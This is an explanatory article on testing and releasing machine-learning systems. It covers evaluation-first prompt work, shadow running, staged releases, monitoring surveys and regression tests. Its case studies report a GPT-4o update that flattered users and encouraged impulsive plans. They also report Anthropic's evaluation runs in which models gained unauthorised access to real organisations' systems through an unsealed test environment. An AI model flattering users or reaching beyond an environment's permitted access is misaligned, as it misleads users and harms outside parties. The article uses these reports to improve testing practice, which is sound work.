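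The best evidence of a benefit comes from an experiment by Lee and Kahng, although it tested developing an evaluation alongside a prompt rather than before it. Sixteen university students wrote prompts for moderating online comments, spending up to ten minutes with each of two tools. The simpler tool let them edit the prompt and add test comments by hand. The other also suggested difficult comments, had them explain why the model's answer was wrong, generated similar cases and proposed changes to the prompt.

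| | Simpler tool | Full tool |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of test comments | 7.9 | 14.2 |
| Test comments that exposed a failure | 27% | 52% |
| Match with the student's own judgement (F1) | 0.56 | 0.69 |

F1 combines the share of unacceptable comments that the model flagged with the share of flagged comments that were unacceptable, and a perfect score is 1. Lee and Kahng measured it on 20 real comments that each student labelled after using the tool.

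The improvement is unlikely to be pure chance, but it can't be credited to testing alone, because only the full tool suggested changes to the prompt. The students also labelled the comments after working with the tool, so the tool may have changed their opinions as well as their prompts.

The reports from companies are encouraging but are weaker evidence. Kohl and colleagues saw faster diagnosis of faults and easier testing, but they had no comparison group and say that measuring the benefits would take a large study. The marketing assistant's developer chose the release thresholds before the main study, but after earlier runs had shown that task success was usually about 92% to 95%. The threshold for task success was 80%. Setting it this way is reasonable for catching a sudden drop, but doesn't show that 80% is good enough for users.

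None of these studies isolates the effect of order, so the strongest reason for the router's team to write its evaluation first is practical. The team will need the labelled messages anyway, and having them from the start lets it check every version of the prompt.

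## Testing after release and failures that earlier tests missed

Some testing of a learned component has to happen after release, however early a team writes its tests, because the evaluation set consists of past messages. Live messages depend on what customers do next and arrive without labels. A team can still decide before release which live results will make it withdraw a version. If it doesn't, users are likely to find the faults before the team does.

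### When the right answer arrives late or never

Suppose the message router handles 4,000 messages a day. When it sends a message about a return to billing, the billing staff forward it, and the team learns where it should have gone. If that takes three days, a fault that starts on Monday shows up on Thursday, after the router has handled another 12,000 messages.

Some routing errors go unrecorded because staff don't forward every misrouted message. Of 1,000 messages, the router misroutes 80, but staff forward only 60 of these and deal with the other 20 themselves. Judging by forwarded messages, the router appears to be 94% accurate, but its true accuracy is 92%. In a busy week staff might forward only 40, and the router would appear to improve.

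A model's decision can also make it impossible to check whether that decision was right. A bank that uses a model to refuse loans can't find out which of the refused applicants would have repaid.

The router's team could have staff label a random sample of live messages. At 20 seconds each, 200 messages would take a little over an hour. This would estimate the router's accuracy to within about four percentage points, which is enough to detect a large drop but not a slow decline.

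### Live tests and what triggers action

| Method | What the team compares | What triggers action | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shadow running | Answers of the new and current versions to the same live messages | Too many disagreements, or errors among them | Mistakes that both versions make; customers' reactions |
| Release to a small share of users | The new version's live results with limits set beforehand | A result outside the limits | Rare failures |
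| Randomised comparison | Results for users whom chance assigned to each version | A difference in a measure chosen beforehand | Whatever the measure leaves out |
| Monitoring | Current inputs and outputs with earlier ones | An unusual change | Errors that leave the totals unchanged |
| Rollback | Results before and after a return to the old version | Any of the above | Damage already done; faults that the old version shares |

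In shadow running, the new router receives copies of live messages, and the team records its answers without acting on them. If the two routers disagree on 5% of messages, staff have 200 a day to review. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* reports that in 2025 more than 75% of the company's critical online uses of machine learning included shadow running. The automatic version of Uber's check mainly looks for shifts in a model's predictions, which doesn't establish which model is right. Shadow running suits a router better than a chatbot, because customers never see the new chatbot's replies and so can't respond to them.

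In a staged release, only a few real users get the new version's answers at first. Uber starts with a small share of traffic and automatically restores the last good version if error rates, response times or processor use exceed set limits. These triggers work for a model that crashes or slows down but might not detect one that quickly returns the wrong answer, so a team also needs a trigger based on answer quality.

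A small release takes a long time to reveal rare failures. If the new router handles 5% of messages, and one message in 200 reports a stolen account, the router receives about one such report a day. If it wrongly sends one in ten of these to returns, the team would have to wait 29 days for a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Shadow running on all messages would collect 29 reports in less than two days.

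Comparing this week's small release with last week's results can also mislead, because a strike by couriers may have changed the messages in between. A randomised comparison, often called an A/B test, avoids this by running both versions at the same time on randomly chosen users. But it needs large groups. In an earlier post on releasing app features, Uber estimated that ruling out a 3% regression in one measure with 90% confidence would take at least 18,000 users across both groups.

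Monitoring continues after the release is complete, when the team can track figures for live messages similar to those it checked in the training data, such as message length and the share of messages routed to each team. These figures need no labels, but they are only indirect signs of quality. If the router starts sending 40 returns messages a day to deliveries and 40 deliveries messages to returns, both teams' totals stay the same. A courier strike can also set off false alarms, as it can in data checks before training. Even without a strike, twenty daily checks, each with a 1% chance of a false alarm, produce about six false alarms a month.

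Rollback limits the harm from a bad version only if the old version still works. It would not help when the company starts selling subscriptions, because the old router has never encountered "my plan" either.

### How teams monitor their systems

Naveed, Grundy and colleagues (2025) surveyed 91 practitioners in 11 countries for *Understanding Practitioners' Perspectives on Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*. Of these practitioners, 77% monitored their live systems, and 70% had run into problems with them. Of all respondents, 47% used automated monitoring, 19% monitored by hand, 9% relied on users' feedback and 2% combined these methods.

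| Time to find and fix a problem | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Less than a day | 16% |
| 1–2 days | 44% |
| 3–5 days | 23% |
| A week | 4% |
| More than a week | 12% |

About 75% of teams that monitored their software after release had encountered problems, compared with about half of those that didn't. Monitoring probably reveals problems that other teams miss, but some teams may have started monitoring because something had gone wrong.

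The 77% may be too high for the industry. More than three-quarters of the respondents lived in Pakistan, Australia or the United States, and people who monitor their systems may have been more likely to respond. Naveed and colleagues also cite a survey of 188 practitioners by Zimelewicz and colleagues, which found that most live models had no monitoring. Both findings could be true, since the first survey would count somebody who monitors only one model out of five as monitoring.

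Missing labels seemed to trouble respondents little. Problems with data quality and availability, which include missing labels, made up only 8% of the monitoring difficulties they described. But only 34% of participants answered the question about these difficulties, and teams that monitor only response times would have no reason to report missing labels because they don't need them.

*An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) examined incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. People, not monitors, detected 38.3% of the incidents in generative AI services, compared with 13.7% in other services. False alarms were also more common, at 11.0% compared with 3.8%. Changing the alarm thresholds would therefore not be enough, because any change that caught more incidents would also raise more false alarms. Chen and colleagues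 note that engineers had adapted many of the monitors from other kinds of service, and that nearly half of the generative AI services were still in development or preview. Users often reported the incidents in which a model gave invalid output.

Faulty code caused 21.5% of the serious Microsoft incidents that Chen and colleagues studied in depth, but engineers resolved only 7.6% of the incidents by changing code. They often preferred a faster remedy, such as a rollback. That makes sense during an incident, but someone still has to repair the code later.

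### OpenAI's withdrawal of a GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, sycophantic. It flattered users and also encouraged their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks before release:

| Test | What it showed |
|---|---|
| Evaluations on fixed datasets | Generally good results, including on behaviour |
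| A/B test with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Hands-on checks by experts | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly covered harm by malicious users |
| Evaluation of sycophancy | None in the release process |

OpenAI had to choose between the good scores and the experts' unease, and it chose the scores. It later called this the wrong decision.

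The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. The update had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training reward signals, and the A/B test also used those ratings, along with users' preferences and usage. If people tend to approve of flattery, the ratings would both train the model to flatter and make the flattering version look better in the test. An independent measure, such as whether the model corrects a user who is plainly wrong, would have been more useful.

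The missing sycophancy test is an example of the testing gap. OpenAI's written principles for its models already discouraged sycophancy, its staff had discussed the risk, and it was researching related behaviour, but nobody had turned the principle into a test that could stop a release.

The release also reached everyone before the team recognized the problem. It began on a Thursday and finished on Friday, but the problem became clear only on Sunday. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night and began a rollback on Monday that took about 24 hours. A slower release would have exposed fewer people, but it might also have produced fewer complaints, and the A/B test had already shown that a small group could miss the problem.

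### Faults that lowered Claude's answer quality

Anthropic's faults in August and September 2025 were in the software that runs Claude, not in the model's training. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), the company's account, describes three that overlapped:

- From 5 August, some requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to the wrong kind of server. This affected 0.8% of its requests at first and 16% at the worst point, after a routine change in how the system spread requests across servers.
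- From 25 August, a wrong setting occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers.
- In late August, new code triggered a fault in a compiler, the program that translates code for the chips. The most likely next word sometimes dropped out of consideration.

Anthropic's existing benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measures didn't show the decline that users were reporting. According to McAllister, the evaluations weren't sensitive enough, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The faults also caused different symptoms on different hardware, so the complaints seemed to contradict each other. Privacy rules slowed engineers further by limiting which conversations they could read.

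An average can hide such a fault. Suppose Claude completes 90% of tasks on the right server and 70% on the wrong one. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall rate falls to 89.8%, too close to 90% for an ordinary test set to detect the difference. If 16% do, it falls to 86.8%, which a test with 2,000 tasks would probably detect. But the test tasks have to pass through the same routing as customers' requests, because an evaluation that calls the right server directly would still give 90%. Detecting the fault required a sensitive evaluation of the live system, which was missing.

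Even thorough testing before release can miss faults. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a fault from March 2026 in its coding agent. A change was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once, when a user returned after more than an hour, but it kept deleting reasoning on every later turn, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. Code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and use by Anthropic's staff all missed the fault. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. One ran only inside the company, so staff weren't using quite the same product as customers.

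In April, a new instruction to keep answers short passed several weeks of internal testing. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop. Anthropic could have run that evaluation before release, but to find the fault in idle sessions, a tester would have had to think of waiting an hour.

### Testing the test environment

A test environment can be faulty too. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which Claude had to break into fictional computer systems. According to the prompt, Claude had no internet access, but the environment was connected because Anthropic and the outside company that built it had misunderstood each other. In six test runs, models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations.

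The tests measured how well the models could hack, but nobody had properly checked that the test environment was sealed off from the internet. Anthropic discovered the connection in July 2026, when it reviewed 141,006 past runs after a similar incident at OpenAI. It acknowledges that checking every route to the internet beforehand and watching the runs live would have helped. It later also criticised the models' conduct, but a sealed environment would have prevented the harm regardless of how they behaved.

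Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the environment's configuration. The company now calls for the isolation to be checked before every evaluation. It also wants testers to confirm that each task has a solution, since a model given an impossible task may look for one outside the test.

A program inside the environment can check isolation by trying to reach an outside address, and the evaluation starts only if the attempt fails. But if the address is mistyped, the attempt will fail even when the environment is open. The tester should therefore also run the program from a computer with internet access and confirm that it connects, much as a TDD programmer makes sure that a new test can fail.

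A search for past failures can also miss some. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a fourth incident, from January, found in records that its first review had missed.

### Live testing with limits

Using live traffic as a test is reasonable if the team limits the possible harm. The number of extra failures before a team stops a bad version is roughly

$$E = N \times s \times \Delta \times t$$

where $N$ is the number of messages a day, $s$ the share that the new version handles, $\Delta$ the rise in its error rate, and $t$ the number of days before the team withdraws it.

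Suppose a system receives 4,000 messages a day, and a new router misroutes two more in every hundred than the old one. If the team releases it to everyone and complaints reveal the fault after five days, it misroutes 4,000 × 0.02 × 5 = 400 extra messages. If it handles only 5% of messages, and the team labels these and takes two weeks to detect the fault, it misroutes 4,000 × 0.05 × 0.02 × 14 = 56 extra messages. The smaller release causes less harm even though the team takes longer to detect the fault.

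In a deliberate live test, the team releases the change to a limited share of users, chooses a measure and a threshold for it, assigns someone to watch the results, and tries out the rollback beforehand. In the AlphaEval survey, the six companies that tested different versions on live users were closer to this than the three that relied on user feedback for testing, though even the six may have lacked thresholds or a rollback plan.

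Users' complaints are still valuable because they can reveal problems that nobody thought to measure. They led to the discovery of all the Claude faults described above. But they are a poor substitute for planned tests, because many users who get a bad answer don't report it and some can't tell that it is bad. For example, a customer whose report of a stolen account is wrongly sent to the returns department knows only that nobody has replied.

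### Turning a live failure into a permanent test

Suppose the company starts selling subscriptions, and the router sends "How do I cancel my plan?" to returns instead of billing. The team can turn the failure into a regression test in five steps:

1. Save the message without personal details, and record the versions of the model, code and settings that handled it.
2. Ask somebody who knows the company's rules for the right team.
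3. Run the test on the faulty version and confirm that it fails.
4. Write other messages about subscriptions, including some for technical support, and keep them out of the training data.
5. Fix the router, confirm that the tests pass, and run them on every later version.

Without the fourth step, the team might fix the router's handling of only one sentence. A router that sends every message containing "plan" to billing would pass the original test but misroute "My plan won't load on my phone".

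The right kind of permanent test depends on where the failure began:

| Live failure | Test that the company added |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o flattered users | Evaluations of sycophancy before release |
| Claude's English answers contained Thai or Chinese characters | A check for unexpected characters during deployment |
| Claude requests went to the wrong servers | Quality evaluations that run continuously on the live system |
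| A change to Claude Code's instructions lowered quality | A broad set of evaluations for every such change |
| A test environment had internet access | A check of isolation before each run, and a deliberately misconfigured exercise for new models |

Some failures are hard to reproduce. The compiler fault at Anthropic appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. Engineers reversed the change for Sonnet 4 as a precaution, although they couldn't reproduce the fault there. A single saved request would be a poor regression test for this kind of fault because it could pass by chance. The team would have to run many requests under different conditions and check that a general rule holds, such as that the most likely word always remains available.

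In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround because the most likely word sometimes went missing. Engineers removed it in August 2025, believing they had fixed the underlying cause, and exposed a deeper fault that the workaround had been hiding. A permanent test based on the December failure could have alerted them and might have prevented part of the trouble, provided that it covered the conditions in which the deeper fault appeared.
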